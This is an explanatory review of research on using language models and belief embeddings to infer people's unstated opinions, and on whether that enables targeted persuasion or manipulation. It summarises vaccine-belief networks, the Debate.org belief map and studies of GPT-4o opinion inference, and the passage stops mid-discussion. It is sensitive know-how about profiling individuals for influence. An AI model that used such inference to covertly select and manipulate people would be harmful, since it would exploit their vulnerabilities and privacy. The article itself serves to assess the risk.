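# Using opinion-predicting language models to target persuasion: what is possible, what the evidence shows and what protects people

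## What is a belief map, and why might it help someone choose whom to persuade?

A belief map arranges many opinions so that those the same people tend to hold are close together or linked. Social scientists have long drawn such maps from survey answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let them use much larger records of what people write and vote for, and estimate what someone thinks about a question they have never answered. Some researchers who build these tools worry that a campaign, a company or a foreign government could use the estimates to decide whom to influence, on which topic and with what message.

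Suppose a stranger wants to change a mother's opinion on vaccinating children against COVID but does not know what that opinion is. The stranger does know that she avoids genetically modified food and suspects that drug companies pressure regulators to hide bad results.

The stranger can make a fair guess from survey data. Weisman and Gibson (2025), in *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents' endorsement of COVID vaccines*, had 1,524 American parents rate statements about nature, medicine, COVID and vaccines. Some statements measured "naturalism", a preference for natural over artificial things (e.g. "It is best to avoid eating genetically modified foods"). The higher parents scored on naturalism, the less willing they were to advise a friend to vaccinate a child. The correlation was −0.52 for naturalism and −0.71 for scepticism about medicine, where 0 means no relation and −1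 a perfect inverse one. About 27% of the variation in vaccine views therefore goes with naturalism and 50% with medical scepticism (the squares of the correlations). The stranger's best guess is that the mother opposes the vaccine, but this guess would be wrong for many parents like her.

Weisman and Gibson also joined the beliefs into a network that predicted each one from the other twelve. It accounted for 70% of the variation among parents whose data they had held back for testing. That figure overstates how well the network would work for a stranger, because the twelve include views on whether COVID vaccines are safe and effective. But in a nationally representative survey of American parents, *Belief correlations with parental vaccine hesitancy* found that beliefs predicted hesitant behaviour better than demographics did, even when those beliefs had nothing to do with vaccines or health.

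An opinion predictor is a model that estimates a person's view on one question from their other views, their traits or their writing. The network of parents' beliefs can serve as one, and so can a general-purpose language model. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted people's survey answers from their other answers with moderate success.

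Some belief maps are networks of links, and others are spaces built from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a computer can measure the distance between two texts as if they were points. In an ordinary embedding, sentences with similar meanings are close together. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, retrained a model on votes from a debating website so that distance would also reflect who agreed with what. "Abortion is morally justified" and "Same-sex marriage should be legal" are about different things, but if many users vote for both, the training moves them closer together. A person whose known opinions are in one region of the space probably holds other opinions nearby.

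### From guessing an opinion to changing it

The political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two kinds of constraint among a person's opinions in a 1964 essay on the beliefs of ordinary voters. Static constraint is how well one opinion predicts the others at a given moment. Dynamic constraint is how far a change in one opinion causes related ones to change. Correlations between survey answers measure only static constraint. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) reports experiments showing that people can have a lot of static constraint with little sign of dynamic constraint.

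The stranger needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between what a person thinks after seeing a message and what they would have thought without it. Suppose one parent would rate the vaccine at 20 out of 100 without seeing a leaflet and at 21 after reading it, while another would go from 50 to 58. The treatment effects are 1 and 8. A good opinion predictor supplies the 20 and the 50, but it takes an experiment to find out whether those ratings help predict the 1 and the 8. Researchers can't observe the same parent both with and without the leaflet, so they give it to a random part of a sample and compare averages. Persuadability is the size of the treatment effect that a given message would have on a given person or kind of person. Researchers can estimate it for kinds of people, but they have to extrapolate from those estimates to a particular mother.

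The feared use of belief maps therefore depends on four claims, each of which can be true or false:

1. Someone can infer opinions that a person has not stated.
2. The inference reveals who is persuadable.
3. Moving one belief moves others, or opens a way to them.
4. A message tailored to the person then works better than a general one.

An actor does not need all four claims to hold. Someone who only wants a better contact list needs the claims about inference and persuadability. Someone who plans to send everybody a different letter can ignore persuadability but needs tailoring to work. The claim about connected beliefs matters most to someone who cannot raise the subject directly, say because the mother will not listen to anything about vaccines, and hopes to start from her views on something else.

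Accurately predicting what someone believes does not necessarily show whether they can be persuaded. If a model confidently predicts that the mother opposes vaccines, she might be a promising target because her view has a lot of room to change, or a hopeless one because all her other beliefs support it. Some research does try to predict susceptibility directly from beliefs. *Belief-Sim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can simulate which demographic groups are prone to believe misinformation, treating the groups' beliefs as the main driver. However, *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* compared language models' simulated answers with three real surveys about misinformation and found that the models consistently exaggerated the link between believing a claim and sharing it, and gave little weight to people's personal networks. Someone who relied on such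 a simulation would probably be too confident that beliefs identify the people who spread falsehoods.

A belief map can also reveal, before anyone spends money on leaflets, that correcting a mistaken belief may not change behaviour. In *Articulating lay theories through graphical models*, Powell, Weisman and Markman (2018) surveyed 1,130 people about childhood vaccines and built a network of 14 beliefs. They had hoped to encourage vaccination by correcting the idea that a baby's immune system has a limited capacity, but in their data that idea had almost no correlation with the intention to vaccinate (−0.097). The network suggested a reason. People who held the idea were more likely to think that vaccines strain the immune system, which discourages vaccination, but also more likely to think that childhood diseases are severe, which encourages it. Correcting the idea might therefore do nothing,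 or might have opposite effects on different parents. The arrows in the network come from correlations plus assumptions about which beliefs shape which, and only an intervention can test them.

### Who has raised the concern

Ma and Powell end their study with a warning about "automated propaganda and targeted misinformation." They reason that persuasion often benefits from understanding what the other person already thinks, so the ability to predict attitudes may be an important part of the ability to persuade. That is plausible, but they measured only prediction and did not try to change anyone's mind.

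*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compares how well demographic facts and previously stated opinions predict a person's views. The paper lists privacy, personalised persuasion and stereotyping among the implications, and later adds consent and fairness. Because the predictions were moderately accurate, the researchers also warn that overconfident guesses can misrepresent individuals and reinforce stereotypes. Someone who acts on such a guess could cause this harm even if targeted persuasion turned out not to work.

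*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) states the fear much more strongly. It warns that a model that understood a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities "could craft maximally persuasive content", and would be able to identify which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that user. But knowing someone's values is different from knowing which argument will move them, and the passage does not separate the two. The paper also warns that a system could gradually shift what its users want toward whatever is commercially or politically valuable. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of why language models persuade, makes the more modest claim that developers could use its findings to make models more persuasive to specific target groups for harmful purposes.

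Most of the people who build these tools have good uses in mind. Papakonstantinou, Zhiteneva and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Belief Inference*, used a specially trained version of GPT-4o to recover the structure of beliefs from social media posts, at a scale that ordinary surveys cannot match. Weisman and Gibson, who wanted more children to get vaccines, used their network to simulate educational campaigns. Messages about how well COVID vaccines protect individuals and communities did best in the simulations. Lee and colleagues expect their methods to help recommendation systems personalise their suggestions. But none of these methods depends on whether the belief that someone wants to spread is true, so a network that helps a health agency find the belief most worth addressing would help an anti-vaccine group in the same way.

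### Persuasion and manipulation

If purpose does not separate good uses of the tool from bad ones, the manner of influence might. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines rational persuasion and manipulation for text that an AI system produces. Rationally persuasive output is likely to shape people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is also likely to shape them, but it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

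El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for both honest influence and manipulation. Other writers use it only for the honest kind, a narrower meaning that is more useful for judging targeted messages. In that sense, persuasion means changing someone's mind by offering reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement.

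Suppose the stranger has correctly guessed that the mother distrusts drug companies. A health worker could respond with safety data from researchers who aren't paid by any drug company. She can check the data and still say no. A propagandist could use the same guess to invent a whistleblower. Someone could also manipulate her without making a false statement, for example by sending frightening material when her child is ill. El-Sayed and colleagues also point out that playing on someone's emotions need not create a false belief.

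They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body. Honest persuasion can also have bad results, since a person who reasons well from incomplete information can still do harm.

With targeting, the mother may never learn why she was sent the leaflet, and many philosophers treat covertness as part of manipulation. But on the account that El-Sayed and colleagues quote from Susser and colleagues, manipulation also requires exploiting a vulnerability in how the person makes decisions. So hiding the reason for contacting her would not be enough to make an honest leaflet manipulative, but it would be manipulative to pick her because she is frightened or grieving and write the leaflet to take advantage of that.

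### Selection and tailoring

Selection is choosing which people to contact. Tailoring is changing a message to suit its recipient. Microtargeting can mean either or both, when based on data about individuals or small groups. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) divides it into three steps: collecting personal data, using them to find groups likely to be susceptible to a message, and sending tailored messages online. In its example, a Green Party wants votes in one Amsterdam neighbourhood. Sending everyone there the same message is ordinary targeting. To microtarget, the party could skip residents who are unlikely to vote for it (selection), then write to some of the rest about cheap solar panels and to others about cars in the city centre (tailoring).

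Each of the two can help without the other. The table gives invented treatment effects, in points on a 100-point scale, for two equal-sized groups of parents under two assumptions.

| Assumption | Group | Message about disease | Message about community benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group is easier to move | Undecided | 6 | 5 |
| One group is easier to move | Opposed | 1 | 0 |
| Each group has its own best argument | Undecided | 4 | 1 |
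| Each group has its own best argument | Opposed | 1 | 4 |

If undecided parents are easier to move and the message about disease works best for everybody, sending it to all parents moves them by 3.5 points on average. Tailoring adds nothing, but contacting only undecided parents raises the average effect per contact to 6 points. If instead each group has its own best argument, any single message sent to everyone averages 2.5 points and tailoring raises that to 4. Choosing one group over the other then adds nothing more.

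Writers on the subject often conflate choosing whom to persuade with tailoring the message. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* notes that a broadcast advertisement reaches people who do not care about politics and people whom its subject does not bother. Better selection would avoid both groups. The advertisement also reaches people whom a different message would have influenced more, which is a reason to tailor messages. The paper then moves from finding the "right" person to customised propaganda, and cites a study in which messages on specific issues raised support for the candidate who sent them. That result may well be sound, but it is little evidence of how accurately anyone can identify susceptible people.

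The confusion can also make targeting look weaker than it is. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) defines microtargeting as tailoring alone. It reports that tailored messages are rarely more effective than the single message that persuades best across the whole population, and infers that using language models to tailor political messages may change less than people have feared. A reader who takes "microtargeting" to include selection could conclude that targeting as a whole does not work. But the same finding would hold even if one group of parents were easier to persuade, and a campaign that picked that group would then get 6 points per contact instead of 3.5.

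## How is a belief map built from people's recorded opinions?

A map made from a survey can only include the questions that someone thought to ask. Weisman and Gibson's network of parents' beliefs, for example, had thirteen beliefs. To cover far more, Lee and colleagues used Debate.org, a website where people argued about any topic they chose, from abortion to whether Batman could beat Spiderman. Their data run from October 2007 to September 2018.

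Each debate had a title, one user arguing for it (PRO) and another arguing against it (CON). Other users could vote on seven items, including which side they agreed with after the debate. Lee and colleagues treated that vote as the voter's opinion. They counted the two debaters as voters for their own sides and dropped ties.

The researchers used GPT-4 to remove titles that did not express an opinion, such as "Batman vs. Spiderman" and "I will lose this debate." This removed 8,914 of the 68,900 titles, leaving 59,986 with nearly 200,000 votes by 40,280 users. On a sample of 50 titles, GPT-4's decisions matched the majority judgment of three of the paper's authors 88% of the time. The filter was sometimes inconsistent, removing "should gay marriage be legal?" but keeping "Should gay marriage be allowed???"

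The researchers then turned each vote into a sentence. A PRO vote on "Abortion is morally justified" became "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified", and a CON vote became the same sentence with "disagree" in place of "agree". Each sentence counts as one belief, and the map consists of the sentences' positions.

### Why an ordinary embedding is not enough

People on opposite sides of an argument often use the same words, so an ordinary embedding can put opponents next to each other. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested for this in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, using opinions people had written on online deliberation platforms. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of each opinion, one that kept the opinion but changed the words and one that kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. An embedding that tracked opinions would place the reworded version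 closer to the original than the reversed one. Across 875 such tests, the best of four standard embedding models got 48% right, and the worst two got 6% and 8%.

In one of their examples, the writer wants something to be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion, but one model still gave the two sentences a similarity of 0.87. A reworded version about keeping legislation secular scored only 0.82. Blair and colleagues treat the difference between two such scores as a sum:

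difference in similarity = part due to stance + part due to wording

An ordinary embedding gives the two parts equal weight. Here the difference is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05, so if the stance part favoured the reworded version, the wording part must have outweighed it. The same models did better on opinions and votes collected from the platforms, where they ranked 58–65% of pairs correctly. Blair and colleagues think they did better almost entirely because people who agree also tend to write alike.

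Their remedy is to train the model on examples where the wording points to the wrong answer. They prove that giving wording any less weight than an ordinary embedding does lowers the model's expected error on such examples. This training significantly improved predictions of people's preferences across 11 datasets.

### How the training works

Lee and colleagues had already used something similar, though they took their examples from votes rather than writing new ones. They retrained Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, on triplets of beliefs.

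Each triplet has an anchor, a positive and a negative. The positive is a belief that people who held the anchor belief also voted for, and the researchers were more likely to sample beliefs that occurred with the anchor more often. The negative is either the direct opposite of the anchor or a belief that people who held that opposite also voted for. If the anchor is agreement that abortion is morally justified, the positive might be agreement that same-sex marriage should be legal, and the negative might be disagreement that abortion is morally justified. With up to five positives and five negatives, one anchor can produce up to 25 triplets. Each training run used about 1.35 million triplets.

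For every triplet, the training procedure calculates a penalty called the triplet loss:

L = max(|a − p| − |a − n| + m, 0)

Here a, p and n are the points for the anchor, the positive and the negative, and |a − p| is the distance between a and p. The penalty disappears once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin, m, which Lee and colleagues set to 5.

Suppose the positive is 4 units from the anchor and the negative is 7. The negative is only 3 units farther away, less than the margin of 5, so the loss is 4 − 7 + 5 = 2. Training then adjusts the model's weights to bring the positive closer and push the negative away. If the positive stays at 4 and the negative reaches 9, the loss is 0 and this triplet stops changing the weights.

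Some voters combine two beliefs that other voters would never combine, so the same pair can be positive in one triplet and negative in another. The distance between the two beliefs ends up reflecting how often the pair is positive and how often it is negative, which lets the map show degrees of association.

The retrained language model works from the text of a belief, so it can give a position to a sentence that nobody has voted on. Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler method that skips the model and links any two beliefs that the same user voted for. This produced a network of 95,976 beliefs in 21,470 disconnected pieces, and even within the largest piece, beliefs about God or abortion were scattered. Two titles that made the same claim in different words counted as separate beliefs, and a new title had no links until somebody voted on it.

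To check whether those positions made sense, the researchers trained the model on four-fifths of the debates and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times with different splits. The model put the positive closer to the anchor than the negative in 95% of triplets from the training debates and 67% from the held-out debates, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of what it learned was specific to the training debates, but some carried over to the others.

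Before retraining, the model got only 38% of the held-out triplets right. It probably did worse than chance because the negative was often the opposite of the anchor and shared almost all its words. Retraining made the model worse at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its correlation with human ratings of similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.72.

### Where opinions and people end up

A map with 768 dimensions can't be drawn, so Lee and colleagues looked for the few directions along which the beliefs varied most. Before retraining, the clearest split was between sentences that began "I agree" and those that began "I disagree", regardless of topic. After retraining, the two kinds of sentence were mixed together, and beliefs on many contested topics formed two clusters.

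Belief in God and opposition to abortion were mostly at one end of the main direction, while disbelief in God and support for abortion rights were at the other. Opinions about gay marriage, evolution and drugs split similarly. Opinions about the PlayStation also formed two clusters, but along a different direction, which suggests they have little to do with politics or religion. Beliefs about education or the USA did not form clear clusters, probably because those words cover many separate issues.

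The researchers place a person on the map by averaging the positions of all the beliefs that person has expressed. The training used no information about anyone's party or religion. But when the researchers coloured each user's point by the party or religion that user had reported, Republicans and Democrats formed visibly separate groups, and so did Christians and atheists.

Users could also state their positions on 48 "big issues" in their profiles. For each issue, Lee and colleagues measured the distance on the map between the average supporter and the average opponent. The distance was greatest for gay marriage, also large for abortion, euthanasia and global warming, and small for smoking bans, term limits and free trade. Issues with larger distances also tended to have larger gaps between Republican and Democratic support (a correlation of 0.63).

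### Predicting a vote

The researchers predict that a person will choose whichever side of a new debate is closer to them on the map. Suppose the map had only two dimensions and a user had expressed two beliefs, at (1, 0) and (3, 0). The user's position is the average of these, (2, 0). The researchers write the title of a new debate as an "agree" sentence (PRO) and a "disagree" sentence (CON), and the model places PRO at (2, 2) and CON at (2, −3). PRO is 2 units from the user and CON is 3, so the predicted vote is PRO.

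Lee and colleagues use two further measures to study when such predictions succeed. The first, the effective radius, describes how scattered a person's existing beliefs are. It is the square root of the average squared distance between those beliefs and the person's position. Both beliefs in the example are 1 unit from (2, 0), so the effective radius is 1. Someone with beliefs at (−3, 0) and (7, 0) would have the same average position and get the same prediction, but their effective radius would be 5.

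Relative dissonance compares the distances to the two sides:

relative dissonance = (distance to farther side − distance to nearer side) ÷ distance to nearer side

In the example it is (3 − 2) ÷ 2 = 0.5, meaning that CON is 50% farther away than PRO. If the distances were 20 and 21, the difference would still be 1 unit, but the relative dissonance would be only 0.05. (Network dissonance, a measure from other research, adds up the conflicts among beliefs that a person already holds.)

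In each split, the researchers tested the rule on about 10,400 users who had voted in both the training and the held-out debates and had an average history of about 11 votes. The table compares the results with those of other methods. Macro F1 is the average of separate scores for PRO and CON predictions, so a method cannot do well by always giving the more common answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
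|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, retrained on votes | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| BERT (an older model), retrained on votes | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| Sentence-BERT, not retrained | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| BERT, not retrained | 54.1% | 49.6% |
| Llama 2, given the user's earlier beliefs | 53.7% | 37.1% |
| Always choosing the majority side | 53.2% | 34.7% |
| Random choice | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The retrained map beats every alternative, but not by much. It predicts a person's side correctly 59% of the time, compared with 53% for always picking the more common side. Retraining raised Sentence-BERT's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, although it improved macro F1 more.

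Llama 2 is a chatbot model from 2023, so its poor result is weak evidence about newer systems. The result also covers only about 85% of the test data, because some users' histories were too long for the model. Malone and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, later tested nine newer general-purpose models on the Debate.org data, and the best reached a macro F1 of 63.5%. But their study included only people with at least five recorded beliefs, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

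Lee and colleagues also ran two harder tests. Accuracy was 56.7% when they predicted the votes of people whose records were not used in training, and 57.4% when they trained on debates before October 2015 and predicted votes in later ones. Removing all debates in the politics category made little difference (60.0%), so the result does not depend on American party politics alone.

### When the predictions are better

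Accuracy rose with the length of a person's voting history and varied by subject. Votes on religion and philosophy were easier to predict than votes on sports, games or debates in the site's "funny" category. A person's opinions on God and abortion, for example, are little help in predicting whether they think soccer is the best sport.

People with tightly clustered beliefs were more predictable than people with the same number of scattered beliefs. In the worked example, the prediction is PRO for both users, but it is more likely to be correct for the user with an effective radius of 1 than for the one with a radius of 5. In the two harder tests, the estimated effect was in the same direction, but with only about 1,000 people in each analysis, the researchers could not rule out that it was zero.

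Relative dissonance had the clearest relationship with accuracy. When it was close to 0, people chose the nearer side about half the time. The proportion rose in a straight line and approached 100% at a relative dissonance of about 1.5, where one side is two and a half times as far away as the other. The user in the example, at 0.5, would therefore have roughly a two in three chance of voting PRO. The relationship was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for Christians and atheists.

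Relative dissonance also helps explain why the map predicted votes better on some subjects than on others. The correlation between a debate category's average relative dissonance and how well the map predicted its votes was 0.92. On religious questions, one side was usually much closer to the user than the other, whereas on "funny" ones the two distances tended to be similar.

Lee and colleagues connect this pattern to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when new information conflicts with what they already believe. On their account, people pick the nearer side because it causes less conflict. This is possible, but the researchers didn't measure discomfort. The distances come from which beliefs other users combined, so people could also produce this pattern by simply adopting the usual set of opinions in their church or party. The researchers say they use "dissonance"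 broadly, to mean distance on the map.

A relative dissonance near 0 means that the map cannot usefully predict a person's vote. The person may be torn, or may have a firm opinion unrelated to anything they have voted on before. These data cannot show whether such people are easier to persuade.

### Why the map shows groups better than individuals

A map can separate Republicans from Democrats clearly and still get 41% of individual votes wrong, because a small difference in probability is enough to separate large groups. Suppose 58% of Christians and 42% of atheists agree with some statement (the numbers are invented). In a sample of 1,000 from each group, 580 Christians and 420 atheists would agree, a difference far too big to be due to chance. But guessing "agree" for every Christian and "disagree" for every atheist would be right only 58% of the time.

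If the straight line between relative dissonance and accuracy is about right, an overall accuracy of 59% implies an average relative dissonance of only about 0.27. This means the side that the map predicted people would reject was typically about a quarter farther from them than the side it predicted they would choose. Cases with a relative dissonance close to 1.5, where the prediction is almost certain, must have been rare.

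One problem is that most users recorded few opinions. Malone and colleagues report an average of 4.77 recorded beliefs across all 40,280 users, and a few very active people account for a large share of the total. Only 5,775 users, about one in seven, had the five or more beliefs that the study required. If someone has recorded only three votes, all about video games, averaging them still produces a point on the map, but we can infer very little from it about the person's view of abortion.

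Averaging also loses information. Someone with strong religious beliefs in one part of the map and strong libertarian beliefs in another may be placed halfway between them, at a point that matches neither. The effective radius can reveal this, but it does not improve the prediction.

The votes themselves are also noisy. Malone and colleagues point out that a recorded stance may not be what the user really believes, and that people's earlier statements may be inconsistent or irrelevant to the new question. Debate.org votes seem especially prone to this. Users voted after a debate, so some may have sided with whoever argued better, and some debaters may have defended a position for fun. No method could predict every vote in such data, and it is unclear how accurate the best possible method would be. Neither study asked humans to make the same predictions, so we don't know whether a perceptive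 person would do better or worse than 59%.

A stranger trying to guess a mother's opinions would therefore find the map more useful for describing a large group of parents than for deciding what to say to her. Its predictions about her would be better if she had a long record of votes on related subjects, but few people on the site had one.

### What the data leave out

The map describes the users of one website. They liked arguing online, and most were probably American. Lee and colleagues warn that opinions may cluster differently in other countries, and that the language model they started with may reflect Western assumptions in its training text.

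The data also end in 2018, before COVID, so they contain no votes on COVID vaccines. The model can give any sentence a position, including "Children should be vaccinated against COVID", but the data cannot be used to check whether that position is right. The test on debates after October 2015 suggests that the map does not go out of date immediately. But the test covers only about three years, and the researchers did not study how the whole map changes over time.

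They published the processed votes, their code and the retrained models, so others can check the results or build on them. Newer studies have tried to work without votes, which few websites collect in a convenient form. Papakonstantinou and colleagues used social media posts and checked their model's output against human labels and survey answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, used discussions on Debate.org and Reddit. They warn that harmless-looking details, such as which band someone follows or what slang they use, can reveal private traits.

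Lee and colleagues recorded which side people chose but did not try to change anyone's mind, so their study does not estimate treatment effects. Lee, the first author, later wrote in *Belief Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2026) that the work "opens a path toward measuring belief change and persuasion", but did not report any such measurements.

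## How well can general-purpose language models infer opinions a person has not stated?

Training the Debate.org map took nearly 200,000 votes. Without collecting any votes, a stranger could tell a chatbot a few things the mother believes and ask what she probably thinks about COVID vaccines. Nobody has trained the chatbot's model for this task, but it has learned from a vast amount of text by people who tend to hold certain opinions together.

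Ma and Powell measured how accurate such guesses are. They rewrote questions from Pew Research Center polls as 64 statements on subjects such as climate, guns and the economy. Then 376 American adults rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. Since every participant rated every statement, the researchers could withhold any answer from GPT-4o and compare it with the model's guess.

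The researchers gave GPT-4o one statement with an answer, such as "strongly agree", and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another statement. They did this for every pair of statements and every possible answer, making 20,160 predictions in total, and used the results to calculate how strongly the model linked each pair. They then compared these implied correlations with the real ones from the survey. For example, survey respondents who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58). Across all pairs, the correlation between the implied and the real figures was 0.77.

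GPT-4o was doing more than noticing when two statements were about the same thing. The figure fell only to 0.72 when the researchers limited the test to pairs that an ordinary embedding rated as dissimilar. An opinion about guns can't be inferred from the wording of a statement about the climate, so the model must have learned which opinions Americans tend to combine.

The next test was more like inferring a stranger's opinions. GPT-4o saw a participant's answers to three or eight statements and predicted their answer to another. To estimate how well those answers could predict another, Ma and Powell also fitted a statistical model to the survey data and tested it on participants left out of the fitting.

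| Answers provided | GPT-4o correct | Fitted model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on similar statements | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 on similar statements | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 on dissimilar statements | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 on dissimilar statements | 41.9% | 45.5% |

Chance accuracy was 29.4%. With eight similar statements, GPT-4o beat chance by about 16 percentage points, and the fitted model beat it by about 20. With eight dissimilar statements, the gains were 12.5 and 16 points. GPT-4o achieved more than three-quarters of the fitted model's gain without any training on the survey. But even the fitted model was wrong about half the time, so most of GPT-4o's mistakes probably occurred because people's opinions only loosely predict one another.

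The scoring was strict, since "agree" counted as wrong if the person had chosen "strongly agree". GPT-4o also had to answer immediately, and might have done better with time to reason. But the researchers used the survey to pick the dissimilar statements that best predicted each answer. A stranger without a survey would not know which of the mother's opinions to ask about.

### Demographics or earlier opinions

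The stranger may know the mother's age, education and religion but none of her opinions. Malone and colleagues compared the two kinds of information for 5,775 Debate.org users. Nine small models that anyone can download predicted the most recent fifth of each user's recorded opinions with a demographic profile, with the user's older opinions, with both and with neither. The researchers removed any older opinion that nearly duplicated the one being predicted. The table gives macro F1 averaged over the nine models, where guessing scores about 50%.

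| Subject | No information | Demographics | Earlier opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 50.5% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| Religion | 50.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| Politics | 50.1% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| Science | 54.5% | 56.6% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Sports | 46.4% | 48.4% | 52.3% | 51.8% |

Demographics and earlier opinions each added about 6 points overall when used alone. Using both added little more, so the information they provide must largely overlap. On sports, earlier opinions helped much more than demographics. Malone and colleagues suggest that religious and political beliefs are tied to social identity, while tastes in sport depend more on personal experience.

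However, the "demographic" profiles included users' self-reported political and religious ideology. If a profile lists someone as an atheist, the model has little left to infer about whether they believe in God. Predictions based only on age, sex, education and income would probably have been less accurate for religion and politics, so the table may overstate what a stranger could learn from such basic facts.

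Longer lists of earlier opinions did not reliably improve scores, which mostly fell once the list passed 50 opinions. The trained map did better with longer lists, so the cause may be that small models handle long inputs badly.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave newer models far richer records. They asked the models to predict how 500 members of a Dutch survey panel answered questions in 2023, using the same people's answers to other surveys in earlier years. GPT-5.4 got 47.8% right with no information about the person and 50.7% with 34 background facts. Adding a summary of the person's past answers, plus the most relevant of those answers in full, raised this to 53.1%, about 5 points higher than with no information.

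In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of more than 1,000 Americans from interviews and surveys, and had the participants answer the test questions again two weeks later. The simulations' accuracy was 83% of the participants' own consistency when the model had the interview, 82% with survey answers and 86% with both. The share of answers the model got right is lower than these scores, because people don't repeat all their own answers. For example, if participants repeated 80% of their answers (an invented figure), a score of 83% would mean that the model got 66% right.

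Predictions based on demographics alone scored 74% on this measure, so the interview and surveys together added 12 points. The participants had agreed to provide all of this information, and few people would do the same for a stranger who wanted to influence them.

### What ordinary writing reveals

Many people do argue in public, though. Papakonstantinou and colleagues collected 3,082 posts by 346 users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They trained GPT-4o further on examples that people had labelled. The system first lists the beliefs a post states outright, then rates from 1 to 7 how likely the writer is to hold some broader belief. For example, one writer argued that there is no logical reason to oppose gay marriage. The system rated the likelihood that this person thinks legalising it has been good for society as 4, and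 the human annotators rated it as 5.

The retrained model came within one point of the agreed human rating 82% of the time, about as often as individual annotators did (81%). GPT-4o without the extra training did so 53% of the time. The retrained model's rate fell to 73% for writers whose posts were not in its training data.

These scores mostly show that the model can understand what a post says. The broader beliefs were on the same topics as the posts, and the researchers compared the model's ratings with those of other readers rather than asking the writers what they thought.

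They also used the ratings to estimate how beliefs correlated across users, and compared these correlations with those in Ma and Powell's survey. The two sets correlated at 0.56, which is a moderate match. The data were sparse, since most users had written about only a few of the topics. At least one link looks odd for American politics: users who put marriage and children first were less likely to think that criminals serve too little time.

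In a 2026 study of online conversations, Lee and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could infer something closer to a hidden opinion, whether people leaned Republican or Democratic, from what they had written. The study included 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party. It also included about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum, but the researchers left out everything these users had written in that forum.

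From a single text, GPT-4o's macro F1 was 65% on Debate.org and 62% on Reddit. It did better when the researchers combined several texts by the same person and relied on those with the highest reported confidence. Using only texts from outside the politics category, it reached 69% on Debate.org and 80% on Reddit. Scores ranged from near chance on the texts where the model's confidence was lowest to above 80% where it was highest.

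Writing about religion, science and health revealed more about a person's politics than writing about sports, music or fashion. Some of the clues were cultural, such as mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift. Others came from political text, because the researchers counted a debate about abortion as non-political if it was filed under health. They then used classifiers to remove texts with political content, repeated the analysis and reported that accuracy remained strong.

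The test was easier than real life in one respect, because it included only Republicans and Democrats, in roughly equal numbers, and the Reddit users were active partisans. Many people have weaker loyalties or none, and their writing probably contains fewer clues.

A person's party is also an imperfect guide to their opinion on a particular issue. Suppose a model identifies the right party 80% of the time, and 70% of each party's supporters take their party's usual side on some issue. Guesses about people's opinions on that issue based on their inferred party will be right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated.

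Conversations with chatbots may reveal more than public posts, because people often mention private matters to a chatbot and what they reveal can accumulate over many sessions. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models inferred personality traits from such conversations and sensitive attributes from text and images. A company that runs a chatbot could probably make better guesses about its users than an outsider.

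### Accuracy about groups and accuracy about one person

Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement. A model that answers "agree" for a random 60% of them matches the group's level of agreement exactly, but on average it is right about only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that answers "agree" for everybody is right about 60% of individuals but overestimates the group's agreement by 40 percentage points. Accuracy about groups is therefore weak evidence of accuracy about individuals, and vice versa.

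Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and had the models predict their answers. For the American survey, the profiles included political views and party. When the models gave a probability for each answer, their predictions for the American population as a whole were very close to the real distribution.

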